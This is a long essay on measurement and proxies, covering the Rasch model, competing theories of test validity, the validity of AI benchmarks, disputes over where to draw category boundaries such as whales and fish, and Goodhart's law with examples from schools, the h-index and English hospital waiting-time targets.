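Here p is the probability that a pupil answers a question correctly, θ (theta) is the pupil's ability, and b is the question's difficulty. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. A pupil whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73 per cent for a pupil one unit above the difficulty and 88 per cent for a pupil two units above it. If this equation holds for every pupil and question, and one answer does not influence another, the number of correct answers contains all the information about ability that the answers provide. Two pupils with 25 correct answers therefore get the same ability estimate, even if they answered different questions correctly.

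The total still isn't a scale with equal steps. If all forty questions are equally hard, going from 20 correct answers to 22 corresponds to a rise in ability of 0.20 units, but going from 36 to 38 corresponds to a rise of 0.75. So when a school compares the average gains of weak and strong pupils, the same gain in marks can represent different gains in ability.

Each condition of the model can fail, and each failure causes a different kind of error. If half the questions are long word problems, the test measures reading as well as mathematics, and a good mathematician who reads English poorly will seem bad at mathematics. If some questions separate strong from weak pupils more sharply than others, they should carry more weight. A pupil who knows nothing can get about a quarter of four-option multiple-choice questions right by guessing. When five questions concern one graph, a pupil who misreads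 it may lose all five marks, so the test is less precise than its length suggests. If one school has practised a particular question, its pupils will find it easier, and anyone applying the model will mistake the practice for ability.

Chance still affects a score even when every condition holds. A pupil with a 60 per cent chance on each of forty questions will typically score within about three marks of 24, or nearly eight percentage points either way, so a difference between 60 and 62 per cent means very little.

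The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a more basic complaint from the psychologist Joel Michell, that psychologists have never seriously tested whether attributes such as ability come in amounts at all. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that fitting a model like Rasch's tests this indirectly, because the model could fit badly. That makes it important to know what to do when a model does fit badly, as it usually does in a large enough sample.

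Rasch had asked in 1960 that models be applicable rather than true, and he returned to the point at a conference in *All Statistical Models are Wrong!* (Rasch, 1973), using a pendulum as the example. The textbook pendulum is a heavy point on a weightless string, swinging without friction. It describes a real pendulum well for a short time, until the swings become noticeably smaller. With a term for friction, the equation works for days before another deviation appears. Geophysicists had no need to correct that one, since they could already measure gravity to seven decimal places. But Rasch had no sympathy for relaxing a statistical test just because the sample was large. He thought the analyst should accept that the model has failed, then find out where it fails and how that harms the intended use.

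In a note published with Rasch's comment, Svend Kreiner applies this to people who use the Rasch model on questions that do not fit it. He says they must show that the model is adequate for their purpose, and that it isn't enough to reply that every model is rejected in large samples. An admissions office could do this by removing the worst-fitting questions and marking the papers again. If almost the same fifty applicants come out on top, the misfit hardly matters for admission. It could still matter for comparing schools, if only some of them had taught the material in the removed questions.

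### Two views of validity

A good fit shows that the answers form a consistent pattern, but not what the questions measure. Forty questions on the laws of cricket might fit the Rasch model very well in a test labelled "general intelligence". Good fit therefore doesn't establish validity, and psychologists disagree about what validity is a property of.

On the prevailing view, validity belongs to the interpretations and uses of scores. Lee Cronbach wrote in 1971 that one validates an interpretation of data, not a test. Samuel Messick's 1989 account, which included the actions people base on scores, made this the standard position. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, proposes writing out the claims that lead from the score to the decision and looking for evidence for each. For a university applicant, the claims might run as follows.

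1. The applicant answered 25 of these 40 questions correctly.
2. The applicant would answer about the same share of similar questions.
3. The applicant understands school mathematics to that degree.
4. The applicant will cope with an engineering course.
5. The university should offer a place.

The later claims are more useful but harder to support. A second version of the paper can test claim 2, but testing claim 4 requires following earlier students through the course. Claim 5 also depends on how many places there are and who else wants one.

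Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, define validity more simply. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid because temperature exists and heat makes mercury expand. Correlation is not enough. Among primary-school children, shoe size correlates with reading skill because both increase with age, but shoe size is not a measure of reading skill. The psychologist McCullough (2017), in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think*, adds that we can be fairly sure some attributes exist without being sure that they affect the instrument, and that the existence of other attributes is itself in doubt.

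The two views differ when a score gets a new use. Suppose a ministry introduces an examination to show teachers which topics need more work, and later uses the marks to decide who may go to university. For Kane, the old evidence supports only the claims that both uses share, and any new claims need their own evidence. For Borsboom and colleagues, the test is as valid as before, provided that learning still causes the differences in marks, and whether to select students by it is a separate question. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, also wants to separate evidence about what a score means from the justification for using it, because using one word for both has confused people.

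Borsboom's definition usefully focuses on what happens when someone sits a test. But it gives only a yes or no answer, and users often need to know how much of the variation in marks is caused by learning, which might be a tenth or nine tenths. It also fits badly with scores that summarise several things. Doctors add up five observations of a newborn baby to get the Apgar score, and the total is useful even if no single attribute causes all five.

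If the ministry then paid schools according to the marks, Kane would ask for a new argument, just as Parker would reassess adequacy after the circumstances of use changed. Borsboom's conditions might still hold, because pupils who had learned more would still score higher even if coaching had inflated everyone's marks. Manheim cites Borsboom and colleagues and warns that rewarding a metric with no causal relation to the goal can do harm. For example, if a teacher notices that pupils who ask questions learn more and starts giving credit for questions, the class may ask more questions but learn less.

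The warning is sound, but it concerns the opposite direction of causation. In a valid measure, the goal affects the score, whereas a reward works only if whatever people do to raise the score also improves the goal. A thermometer is a valid measure of room temperature, but someone who earns a bonus for high readings can still hold it over a candle. A measure that is valid in Borsboom's sense can therefore fail when it becomes a target. Kane's question then has to be asked again, and knowing what causes the scores helps to answer it because it suggests what else could change them.

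### The validity of AI benchmarks

Developers compare large language models, the AI systems that write text and code, using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The tasks may be school problems, but people often interpret the scores as measures of something much wider, such as "reasoning". In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well benchmark creators support such interpretations. They started from 46,114 papers given at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, narrowed these to 522 using keywords and an AI model, and had 29 experts select and assess the final 445.

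About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Only 53 per cent offered any evidence of validity, and fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. When comparing models, 16 per cent of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so most of the results were incomplete by the metrologists' standard. These percentages are approximate, as two reviewers who assessed the same 46 papers reached only moderate agreement (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies published on their own.

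Bean and colleagues examine in detail the well-known benchmark GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. They judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but are more doubtful that it measures logical reasoning. They also think scores have probably risen partly because the questions, or close copies, were in the models' training data. As Kane's approach would lead one to expect, the modest claim about arithmetic has good support, while the more ambitious one about reasoning has little.

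Bean and colleagues looked at what benchmark creators wrote. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues examined models' scores, adapting a method that Donald Campbell, of Campbell's law, published with Donald Fiske in 1959. Measures of the same thing should agree with one another and agree less with measures of other things. The team ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They excluded four on which the models scored too much alike and four whose results depended heavily on answer format, then compared the models' rankings on the remaining 48.

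Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as benchmarks within each category agreed with one another, so the two categories may not measure different things. Safety benchmarks that shared a label such as "bias" or "refusal" (declining harmful requests) often agreed weakly or not at all. The format of the questions and scoring predicted agreement better than the concept did, with coefficients of 0.28 and 0.14 respectively.

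The clearest example is BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. The ranking of models by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers often publish this accuracy figure as their only result on bias when they release a commercial model, but an improvement in it may show better reasoning and reveal little about prejudice.

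Borsboom would not accept correlations as proof of what a benchmark measures, and Desai and colleagues are careful about them too. Some of the agreement between reasoning and knowledge scores could come from a general ability that raises scores on everything, which their analysis does not control for. They checked their results on individual answers with a one-parameter Rasch-type model, which assumes a single underlying ability, and they acknowledge that this will not suit every benchmark. Weak agreement among bias benchmarks does not prove that they are bad, because "bias" may refer to several things that do not vary together. In that case, a good score on one gives little reason to expect a good score on another.

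## Categories as models, and whether any useful boundary will do

Schools sort marks into pass and fail, and police sort crimes into solved and unsolved. People use categories like these to infer what they can't observe about a thing from what they can, so a category is a model too. But people choose where a category ends, which they can't do with the height of a mercury column, so it is less obvious that a category can be wrong. Some writers deny that it can.

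### From visible features to hidden ones

In *Disguised Queries*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a factory where a new worker sorts objects into two bins. Blue egg-shaped objects are "bleggs" and red cubes are "rubes". Bleggs are also furry, flexible and opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent. The objects are sorted for the metal inside, which is usually vanadium in a blegg and palladium in a rube. The worker can't see the metal without a scanner, so infers it and the other properties from colour and shape.

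About 98 per cent of ordinary bleggs contain vanadium, but only 95 per cent of purple ones and 92 per cent of hard ones do. Someone who hears only the word "blegg" will therefore be a little too confident that a hard one contains vanadium. In return, the category makes the objects much simpler to describe. In *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021), the blogger Zack M. Davis describes a version of the factory in which a full description of the objects takes a table of 128 probabilities. With three categories (blegg, rube and other), 57 numbers are enough.

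People can also reason from one category to another once they have arranged them in a taxonomy, an ordered set covering a field. The blog post *50 words for snow 2 or the economics of cultural categories* quotes an example from López and colleagues (1997). Someone who learns that lions digest their food fast may conclude that aardwolves probably do too, because felines and hyenas are both carnivores.

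An invented example shows how moving a boundary can make a label less informative. A delivery contains 50 blue eggs, called "bleggs", and 50 red cubes, called "rubes". Vanadium is present in 98 per cent of the eggs and 2 per cent of the cubes. A manager then picks ten cubes at random and relabels them as bleggs. Of the 60 bleggs, 49 + 0.2 = 49.2 now contain vanadium on average, so the chance that a blegg contains vanadium falls from 0.98 to 49.2/60 = 0.82. Someone who expects vanadium in every blegg and in no rube used to be wrong about 2 objects in 100, and is now wrong about nearly 12. Anyone looking at the objects can still tell which are cubes, so the change harms people who have only the label to go by, such as the drill operators in the next room.

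### When one question stands in for several

In a harder case from Yudkowsky, the scanner finds palladium in a blue, furry, flexible egg, so the worker should throw it in the rube bin. But almost all bleggs glow faintly in the dark, and those with palladium inside glow as often as the rest, so anyone who wants to know whether this object glows should treat it as a blegg. Once we know which bin it belongs in and what to expect in the dark, asking whether it is "really" a blegg tells us nothing more. Yudkowsky calls such a question a disguised query because people ask it in place of another question, which can differ from case to case.

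The blogger tsvibt (2025), in *Constructing and coordinating around complex boundaries*, analyses the question "Is an embryo a person?" in this way. People who ask it may want to know whether abortion in a given week of pregnancy should be illegal, whether it is immoral, or whether a clinic may discard an embryo it created in a laboratory. Someone could reasonably answer these questions differently, but a single ruling on the word "person" seems to answer them all.

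### The dispute over whales and fish

*Where to Draw the Boundary?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that definitions can be mistaken because categorizing is "a guessing endeavor". Someone who lists dolphins with salmon, guppies, sharks and trout has guessed that these animals have something important in common, and the guess may be wrong.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander took a different view in a 2014 essay, *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories*, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019) later released as audio. Some atheists argue that the Bible is fallible because it calls the whale that swallowed Jonah a fish. Alexander replied that even if the ancient Hebrews had known all about genetics, calling a whale a fish would not have been "wrong, false, or incorrect". He imagined King Solomon with one ministry for sea creatures and another for land animals. Hunting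 whales takes ships and sailors, so the sea ministry should handle them, and a ministry of mammals would have been no use to Solomon.

1. Things resemble one another in many respects, and nothing in the world dictates which of these a word must follow.
2. A boundary between categories is therefore neither true nor false. Like a national border, it only has better or worse consequences.
3. Accurate prediction is one of those consequences, but others count too, including the welfare of the people whom the category describes.
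4. People may therefore draw a boundary where it best serves human needs, even if a different one would group similar things more neatly.

Davis (2019), in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?*, and again in the 2021 essay, gave an argument that can be put like this.

1. Someone who hears a category word uses it to infer features that the speaker has not mentioned.
2. How often those inferences are right depends on which features occur together in the world, and nobody can change that by choosing a definition.
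3. Category words exist to convey this kind of information, so the only good reason for preferring a boundary is that it helps people predict what they care about.
4. A boundary moved for any other reason therefore misleads whoever relies on the word.

Davis accepts that things resemble one another in many respects, but holds that only prediction can be a reason for placing a boundary. Alexander can accept everything Davis says about inference, but he has to hold that category words have purposes other than conveying information.

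Davis also rejects the comparison between categories and national borders. People use some of a thing's features to guess its category, then use the category to guess its other features, but nobody uses a town's latitude to guess its country and then the country to guess its longitude. Nobody's predictions got worse when the United States bought Alaska, far from its other territory, but when a sorting program starts to report some rubes (red cubes) as bleggs, the factory wears out its drill bits on them.

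The two disagree less about whales than one might expect. Davis grants that sailors had good reason to want a word for finned, swimming creatures. Someone who knows only that dolphins live in water can correctly predict that they have fins and streamlined bodies, but would be wrong to predict that they lay eggs, as 97 per cent of known fish species do. Davis also grants that our values affect which features we want to predict. A chemist who had never heard of human beings would see little in common between cyanide and hemlock. We group them as poisons because we care about human health, but once we care about it, we can't choose which substances are poisonous. In the discussion *Are some categories ("whales as mammals") more useful than others*, a reader defending Alexander pointed out that Alexander never claimed categories were wholly arbitrary.

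They differ over whether to move a category's boundary because of the effect the word has on people. A political map can leave out all mountains because its readers want to know about something else. Davis contrasts this with leaving Mount Everest off a map of mountains because the mapmaker's sister died there.

Both writers also had in mind the question of how to classify transgender people. Alexander goes on to argue for classifying them by the gender they identify with, because this places little burden on others and spares transgender people suffering. In *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context* (Davis, 2020), Davis describes the 2019 post as a covert reply to Alexander and holds that statements such as "trans women are women" should be argued on their empirical merits. A general theory of boundaries can't settle this disagreement, because people use the word "woman"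 to answer different questions in medicine, law, sport and everyday courtesy.

### How much a badly placed boundary costs

Davis uses a calculation to show why some categories are more informative than others. Suppose someone has to guess a number drawn at random from 1 to 8. The best guess is 4.5, and the average squared error is 5.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even rules out half the possibilities but reduces the error only to 5. Learning whether it is above or below 4.5 also rules out half but reduces the error to 1.25, because the remaining numbers are close together. In Davis's factory, the error is 13.63 for someone who knows nothing about an object and 1.38 for someone who knows its ordinary category. The error is 4.12 with a gerrymandered boundary that puts some unlike objects together.

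These figures depend on what counts as close. In the LessWrong discussion of the 2021 essay, Davis concedes that squared error was an ad hoc choice, and that for someone who cares only whether a number is even, 2 is more like 12,342 than like 3. So the result depends heavily on the purpose, which is part of Alexander's point. But once someone has chosen a purpose, the data determine which boundary serves it best.

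The charge of deception needs a separate argument. Davis imagines a seller whose receipt lists 60 gold bars and 20 silver ones, when the crate holds 40 of each. The seller might be lying, in a market where buyers know that a third of the bars sold as gold are silver. Or the seller might define "gold" to include silver bars with odd serial numbers, and buyers might know that too. Davis argues that the two cases don't differ in practice, since the buyer gets the same receipt, metal and expectations in both.

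A reader objected that a redefinition deceives nobody if the speaker is open about it. Davis replied that a lie would then not be deceptive either, as long as the listener had already allowed for it. If deceiving means producing a false belief, the reader is right, because a buyer who expects a third of the "gold" to be silver believes nothing false. But openness doesn't restore the lost information, and the buyer still can't tell which bars are gold. In the factory count, someone who knows about the ten extra cubes will correctly put the chance of vanadium at 0.82 but will still be wrong about nearly 12 objects in 100.

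It is also hard to be open about changing what a familiar word means, because most people learn its meaning from past use. Davis gives the example of job titles. Suppose two-thirds of jobs have low pay and a modest title, and one-third have high pay and a grand title. An applicant can then tell from the title whether the pay is high, which is 0.918 bits of information (one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds). Employers then give half the badly paid workers grand titles, so that a man who sorts bleggs for $9.50 an hour becomes Vice President of Sorting. Only half the grand titles now go with high pay, and the information falls to 0.252 bits. An applicant who hasn't heard about the change will overestimate the chance that a job with a grand title pays well.

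But Davis's premise that category words exist only to convey information is too strong. A law that makes people adults at 18 gives them a right to vote, and a fixed age is easy for everyone to apply. The law does not predict that anything will happen to people on their birthday. Davis allows that people may settle on a less accurate boundary because it is easy to agree on. In the 2021 essay, Davis even accepts that it might be right to count poor imitations as "meat" if this prevented great suffering among animals, and insists only that diners would then make worse predictions about their food. Alexander could agree with that and still think preventing the suffering matters more.

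### Causes, plural classifications and social aims

Philosophers had been working on the same problem for decades in the study of natural kinds, categories that reflect real divisions in the world. The American philosopher Richard Boyd argued from the late 1980s that many such kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some cause keeps them together, and that no single property is essential. A tiger may lack stripes or a leg, but common descent, interbreeding and shared ways of growing still make tigers alike.

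Boyd's theory gives a reason to expect the pattern to continue, which a table of frequencies does not. Yudkowsky's sorter doesn't know why blue eggs contain vanadium, and so can't know whether they still will if the factory changes its supplier. The theory also explains why whales fall into two good categories. Water slows down a badly shaped swimmer, so natural selection has given whales and tuna similar outlines. Descent from early mammals accounts for a longer list of traits, including lungs, milk and warm blood. *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* (Davis, 2021) discusses the objection that it is arbitrary to prefer ancestry to visible traits. The number of traits that ancestry explains is a good answer for a biologist, but it is less relevant to someone designing a net.

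Ancestry does not give "fish" a tidy boundary either. *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* (2021) quotes the researcher Nate Soares arguing that if "fish" had to mean a complete branch of the family tree, mammals would be fish too. The last common ancestor of salmon and sharks was also an ancestor of cows. The reply also notes that a word can have several senses. "Water" sometimes includes ice and sometimes doesn't, so when ice matters, a listener may have to ask which is meant.

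The British philosopher John Dupré takes the pluralist view that there are many legitimate ways to classify the same things, each based on real similarities. For example, botanists used to place onions and garlic in the lily family, a grouping of no interest to a cook. In The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?*, Dupré argues that whales were fish as long as ordinary speakers used the word that way, that people gave up this usage for bad reasons, and that whales are no longer fish because almost all educated people now agree that they aren't. Even "whale" is biologically arbitrary, since a sperm whale is more closely related to a dolphin than to a blue whale. Dupré's argument is convincing about what the word means, but it doesn't show that every usage supports equally good inferences. Even if all speakers agreed to call whales fish, it would be wrong to infer that whales lay eggs.

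Sally Haslanger, an American philosopher, proposed in 2000 that we should sometimes ask what we want to use a concept for before we define it. She wanted to identify and fight injustice, so she defined women, roughly, as people whom a society subordinates because of bodily features it takes as signs of a female role in reproduction. Critics objected that this excludes any woman who escapes subordination, and Katharine Jenkins argued in 2016 that it also leaves out some trans women.

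Haslanger's proposal partly fits each side of the bloggers' dispute. She chose the features for a social aim, as Alexander would permit, but whether a particular person has them is a matter of fact, as Davis would require. A reader who confuses her sense of "women" with the ordinary one can mistake a definition for an empirical finding. "All women are subordinated" is true by definition in her sense, but in the ordinary sense it is a large empirical claim.

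### One label for two purposes

Parker's standard of adequacy for purpose applies to categories as it does to other models. Solomon's officials and a modern anatomist can both have categories adequate for their own purposes. A commenter on Alexander's essay points out that ancient Hindu astronomers counted nine *graha*, a word that now means planet. These were the five planets visible to the naked eye, the Sun, the Moon and the two points where the Moon's path crosses the Sun's. The commenter thinks such categories hinder knowledge. This grouping was a poor basis for explaining why planets move as they do but a sensible one for predicting eclipses, which happen only when the Moon is near one of those two points.

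A label can cause disputes when people use it for different purposes. In 1818 a New York inspector sued a merchant for buying whale oil without the inspection that a new law required for fish oil. The court heard evidence on whether a whale is a fish. The historian D. Graham Burnett, who wrote a book on the trial, told Cabinet (2007) that whales had become a decisive case for the new taxonomy based on comparative anatomy. But anatomy could not settle whether buyers of whale oil needed an inspector. The jury decided for the inspector, but the legislature soon exempted whale oil, so the need for inspection no longer depended on whether a whale is a fish.

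A school can create the same difficulty with the word "pass". Suppose 60 of its 100 pupils score 50 or more, and nine in ten of these would cope with an engineering course. Another 20 score between 40 and 49, and four in ten of them would cope. The school wants these 20 to be able to stay for another year, but its rules require a pass, so it lowers the pass mark to 40. The new mark may be a sensible boundary for deciding who should continue, but the share of passes who would cope with engineering falls from 90 per cent to about 78. A university that still reads "pass" in the old way will admit more students who fail, even though the school's teaching is no worse and nobody has paid it for passes. The school could have avoided the problem by recording "passed" and "may stay on" separately.

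## The argument that a target stops measuring, premise by premise

A measure can differ from its goal for decades without misleading anyone who knows what it can be used for. Goodhart's law is the further claim that making the measure a target spoils it. The general argument for this claim has four premises.

1. The proxy was informative about the goal under the conditions in which somebody checked it.
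2. The proxy is not identical with the goal.
3. How informative the proxy is depends on features of those conditions.
4. Using the proxy as a target changes at least one of those features.

People usually conclude that the proxy will become less informative unless somebody checks it again. For example, the marks in a school examination may have predicted success at university for years. Marks are not the same thing as learning, and they predicted well partly because teachers covered the whole syllabus and had little reason to guess the questions. A ministry that starts paying schools for marks gives teachers a reason to guess the questions.

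The conclusion needs two corrections. Rechecking a proxy shows whether it is still informative but does not keep it so, and a change in conditions can make a proxy better. Suppose pupils sit a test that counts for nothing. Their learning has a variance of 100, and the discrepancy between marks and learning has a variance of 50, of which 40 comes from differences in effort and 10 from luck. If all these are independent, learning accounts for 100/150, or 67 per cent, of the variance in marks. The school then announces that the marks will decide who gets a scholarship. Everyone tries hard, so the variance due to effort disappears, but some families pay for coaching that raises marks without adding to learning. If the coaching contributes an independent variance of 10, learning accounts for 100/120, or 83 per cent, and the test measures learning better than before. If it contributes 90, the share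 falls to 50 per cent.

So the four premises show only that the old evidence no longer settles how informative the proxy is. To conclude that the proxy has become less informative, we need another premise, that the target mainly encourages ways of raising the proxy that do little for the goal. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect this, which is that such ways often seem to be easier than those that advance the goal.

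### What "all models are wrong" supplies

Box's saying supports only the premise that the proxy is not identical with the goal. It applies equally to measures that nobody aims at and measures that decide careers, so it cannot explain why the latter should deteriorate. There are also some discrepancies that nobody can exploit. If examiners make random mistakes in adding up marks, the marks are wrong, but no pupil can aim for a mistake in their favour. Box's saying cannot settle whether people can and will enlarge a discrepancy, because that is a factual question about each measure.

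The argument needs this premise because anyone who aims at a proxy identical to the goal is aiming at the goal. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) gives two reasons why competitive systems rarely make the proxy match the goal. Both are limits that better intentions would not remove. The first is time, because a journal has to accept or reject an article before anyone can know whether other scientists will be able to replicate the result. The second is resources, because a test can have only so many questions and an article only so many reviewers.

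### Tracking and steering

People can use a measure to track a goal or to steer towards it. An inspector tracks learning by reading pupils' marks and inferring what they know, without changing whatever produces both the marks and the knowledge. A ministry that wants to steer tries to raise the marks, or rewards schools for raising them, and hopes that learning will follow.

Using marks to compare schools and using them as a target depend on different facts. In an invented case, schools whose average mark is ten points higher usually score eight points higher on a long, independent assessment of learning. The ministry begins to pay for higher marks, and marks rise by ten points, but results on the independent assessment rise by two. The figure of eight was correct, and it may still be correct as a comparison between schools. But the ministry needed to know what happens to learning when people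 raise marks to earn money.

Parker's standard therefore requires new evidence that the marks are adequate. The ministry could get it by paying a random half of the schools and then comparing all of them on an assessment that carries no reward. Twenty more years of marks from schools without payments would not provide it.

John and colleagues explain the difference by sorting actions into those that affect only the goal, only the proxy, or both. Their opening example is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid for dead rats and later, when the corpses piled up, one cent for each tail. Catching and killing a rat served both the goal and the proxy. But people soon began to cut off rats' tails and let the rats go, and to breed rats for their tails. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their stock and the number of rats surged. Before the reward, a rat's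 tail was good evidence of a dead rat because nobody had any other reason to collect one. Manheim and Garrabrant list cheating as one of four mechanisms that can make a proxy stop being good evidence.

### When the target is the thing people care about

In *Goodhart as epistemologist*, the economist and writer Dan Davies objects that some targets remain perfectly good measures, and gives three examples. A thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, which remains a good measure of what the thermostat is for. The number of smallpox infections was a very good measure of progress towards eliminating the disease. Central banks have mostly stopped steering by the money supply and now target inflation itself, which has its own problems but not the ones Goodhart met. On this view, Goodhart's law concerns policy based on proxies for the hidden internal states of complex systems. Davies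 also thinks that a law against all targets would rule out management, because nobody can run a large organisation without numbers that trigger action when they stray too far from the norm.

One reply is that each of these targets is still a proxy. A smallpox figure is a count of reports. Somebody has to see the patient, tell smallpox from chickenpox and send in a form, and an official who would lose their job over an outbreak may not send it. A price index is an average over a basket of goods, weighted by household spending and adjusted for changes in quality, and a government could hold it down by freezing the prices of a few items in the basket. Even a thermostat measures only the temperature beside one wall, so a lamp underneath it can leave the rest of the room cold.

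This reply defends the premise that proxy and goal differ, but not the conclusion. In all three cases, making the measure a target hardly changes the gap between it and the goal. A boiler can change the reading only by warming the air. Interest rates affect spending in general and cannot single out the goods in the basket, and in most countries the central bank does not compile the index. An official can hide a smallpox outbreak for a few weeks, but the disease spreads and cases appear in the next district. Davies is right that these targets stay informative. They do so because people have few ways of moving the measure without moving the goal. That is a matter of degree and can change. If central bankers compiled the price index themselves, it would deserve less trust.

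Davies concludes from these examples that we should target what we care about, even when something related is much easier to measure. He describes "teaching to the test" as a failure to test for the outcomes one wants. This is true of some tests, and few people complain when learners practise for a driving test, because they are practising driving. But the advice is harder to follow when forty questions have to represent thousands. Even if every question tests just what the examiners care about, a teacher who learns which forty are coming can skip the rest, as Campbell's contractors did in Texarkana. Davies acknowledges that choosing the right target doesn't guarantee success and that people can game a system in many other ways.

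### Weak points in the other premises

Often nobody checked the proxy before making it a target. The officials in Hanoi had no census of rats, so they could not know how closely the number of tails followed the number of rats, even in the first week. A scheme like that can fail badly without being good evidence of a Goodhart effect.

The premise that informativeness depends on conditions is nearly always true, but the dependence may be slight. Biologists who study how animals choose mates have looked for signals that an animal cannot fake because they are physically tied to its health. Red and orange pigments called carotenoids are a famous candidate, and many female birds and fish prefer redder males. According to John and colleagues, some male fish have evolved to make other pigments, which may be easier to produce, and some male birds have feathers whose structure strengthens the colour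 without more pigment. The females cannot always tell the difference. So even a physical tie may hold only until a substitute evolves, though that may take a very long time.

Using the proxy as a target may also change nothing that matters. The reward may be too small for people to bother with, or something else may keep the proxy tied to the goal. For example, a company that pays bonuses for the wrong thing loses money, so its managers have to correct the scheme or risk bankruptcy.

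### Four conclusions that people run together

Someone who says that a target has "failed" may mean any of four things:

- The measure discriminates less, so that a difference in marks reveals less about a difference in learning.
- The goal stops improving while the measure continues to rise.
- The goal gets worse.
- The practice becomes corrupt, because people cheat or do work they could not defend.

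Any of these can happen without the others. Strathern's 2.1 can distinguish less well between students because they work harder. John and colleagues retell a story about the Lincoln Electric Company, which paid its typists by the keystroke. Typists apparently spent their lunch hours tapping a single key. This was corrupt and made the count useless as a measure of work, but the letters they typed in the afternoon may have been as good as before.

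The difference between a goal that falls short and a goal that gets worse is easiest to see with numbers. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth), the philosopher Sven Neth uses a model with limited resources and a proxy that leaves out some of the things that matter. In a school version of his main example, what matters is the sum of the school's levels in mathematics, x, and music, y. Each further point in a subject costs twice as much as the last, and the budget requires that 2ˣ + 2ʸ be at most 20. The examination covers only mathematics. A school that cares only about the examination will put everything into mathematics and end at x = 4.25 and y = 0, a total of 4.25. The best possible total is 6.64, with both subjects at 3.32.

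| Starting point | Total at the start | Total after maximising the examination | Change | Shortfall from the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2, y = 2 | 4 | 4.25 | +0.25 | 2.39 |
| x = 3, y = 3 | 6 | 4.25 | −1.75 | 2.39 |

Both schools fall equally far short of what they could have achieved, but the examination has slightly improved the weak school and seriously damaged the good one. Neth therefore separates the loss compared with the ideal from the loss compared with the status quo. He shows that if having none of some neglected feature would be worse than the present state, whatever else improved, then maximising the proxy must eventually make things worse than they were. Many schools plausibly meet that condition. But the result describes what happens if people push the proxy as far as it will go, and doesn't establish when that would happen. A school that moves a few hours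 from music to mathematics has not reached that point and may never reach it.

### The h-index and scientific awards

*The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021) provides some of the best data on a measure that has come to discriminate less. Koltun and Hafner took 1,000 of the most cited researchers in each of biology, computer science, economics and physics. For each year, they ranked the researchers by h-index and by the number of awards they had won, such as Nobel Prizes and memberships of national academies. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they disagree.

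In physics, tau stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010 and then fell to 0.00 by 2019. The average over all four fields and two databases fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019. The index also became worse at predicting awards five years ahead, with tau falling from 0.32 for predictions made in 2004 to 0.24 for those made in 2014.

Hirsch proposed the index in 2005, and hiring committees and funders adopted it, so the timing of the decline is consistent with Goodhart's law. But Koltun and Hafner connect the decline with growing numbers of co-authors. Highly cited physicists averaged 121 co-authors per paper in 2004 and 952 in 2019, and the h-index counts every citation in full for each co-author. When they divided the citations among co-authors and recalculated the index, its average tau was slightly higher in 2019 (0.32) than in 1989 (0.28). Extremely long author lists are only part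 of the explanation, because the ordinary index's tau also fell among researchers who averaged no more than 100 co-authors per paper.

The study did not test whether scientists shared authorship more widely because the h-index rewards it. Some probably did, since adding a colleague's name takes little effort and helps the colleague. But a particle detector needs thousands of people regardless of how committees judge scientists. Other citation measures that ignore the number of authors also declined as measures, including some that few committees have ever used. We would expect this if authorship changed for reasons unrelated to the h-index, but also if scientists shared it because of the index, since that would inflate all of these measures. Comparing countries or fields that rely heavily on the index with others that don't would be more informative.

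The figures cover less than the title suggests. All the researchers were among the most cited in their fields, so the index might still separate strong from weak candidates for a first job. Awards are also a proxy for scientific quality. And even if the target caused the whole decline, the study would show only that the index distinguishes less well between researchers, since it did not examine whether the science got worse.

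### Waiting times in English hospitals

English hospitals provide better evidence about cause and effect, and most of it goes against the slogan. In 2000 the English government began to impose maximum waiting times for planned inpatient treatment, which fell in steps from 18 months in March 2001 to six months by December 2005. It published each hospital's results, and managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs. Critics called the regime "targets and terror". Scotland had shared England's health policy until 1999 but did not adopt the regime, so researchers could compare how waits changed in the two countries.

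Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, found that the policy cut the share of people on the list who had waited more than six months by about 20 per cent, and the share who had waited a year or more by about 60 per cent. They point out that Scotland had official waiting limits too, so the study compared strictly enforced targets with loose ones that carried no sanctions. Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009), in *Naming & Shaming*, made a similar comparison with Wales, and an earlier version of their work also found that the targets reduced waits.

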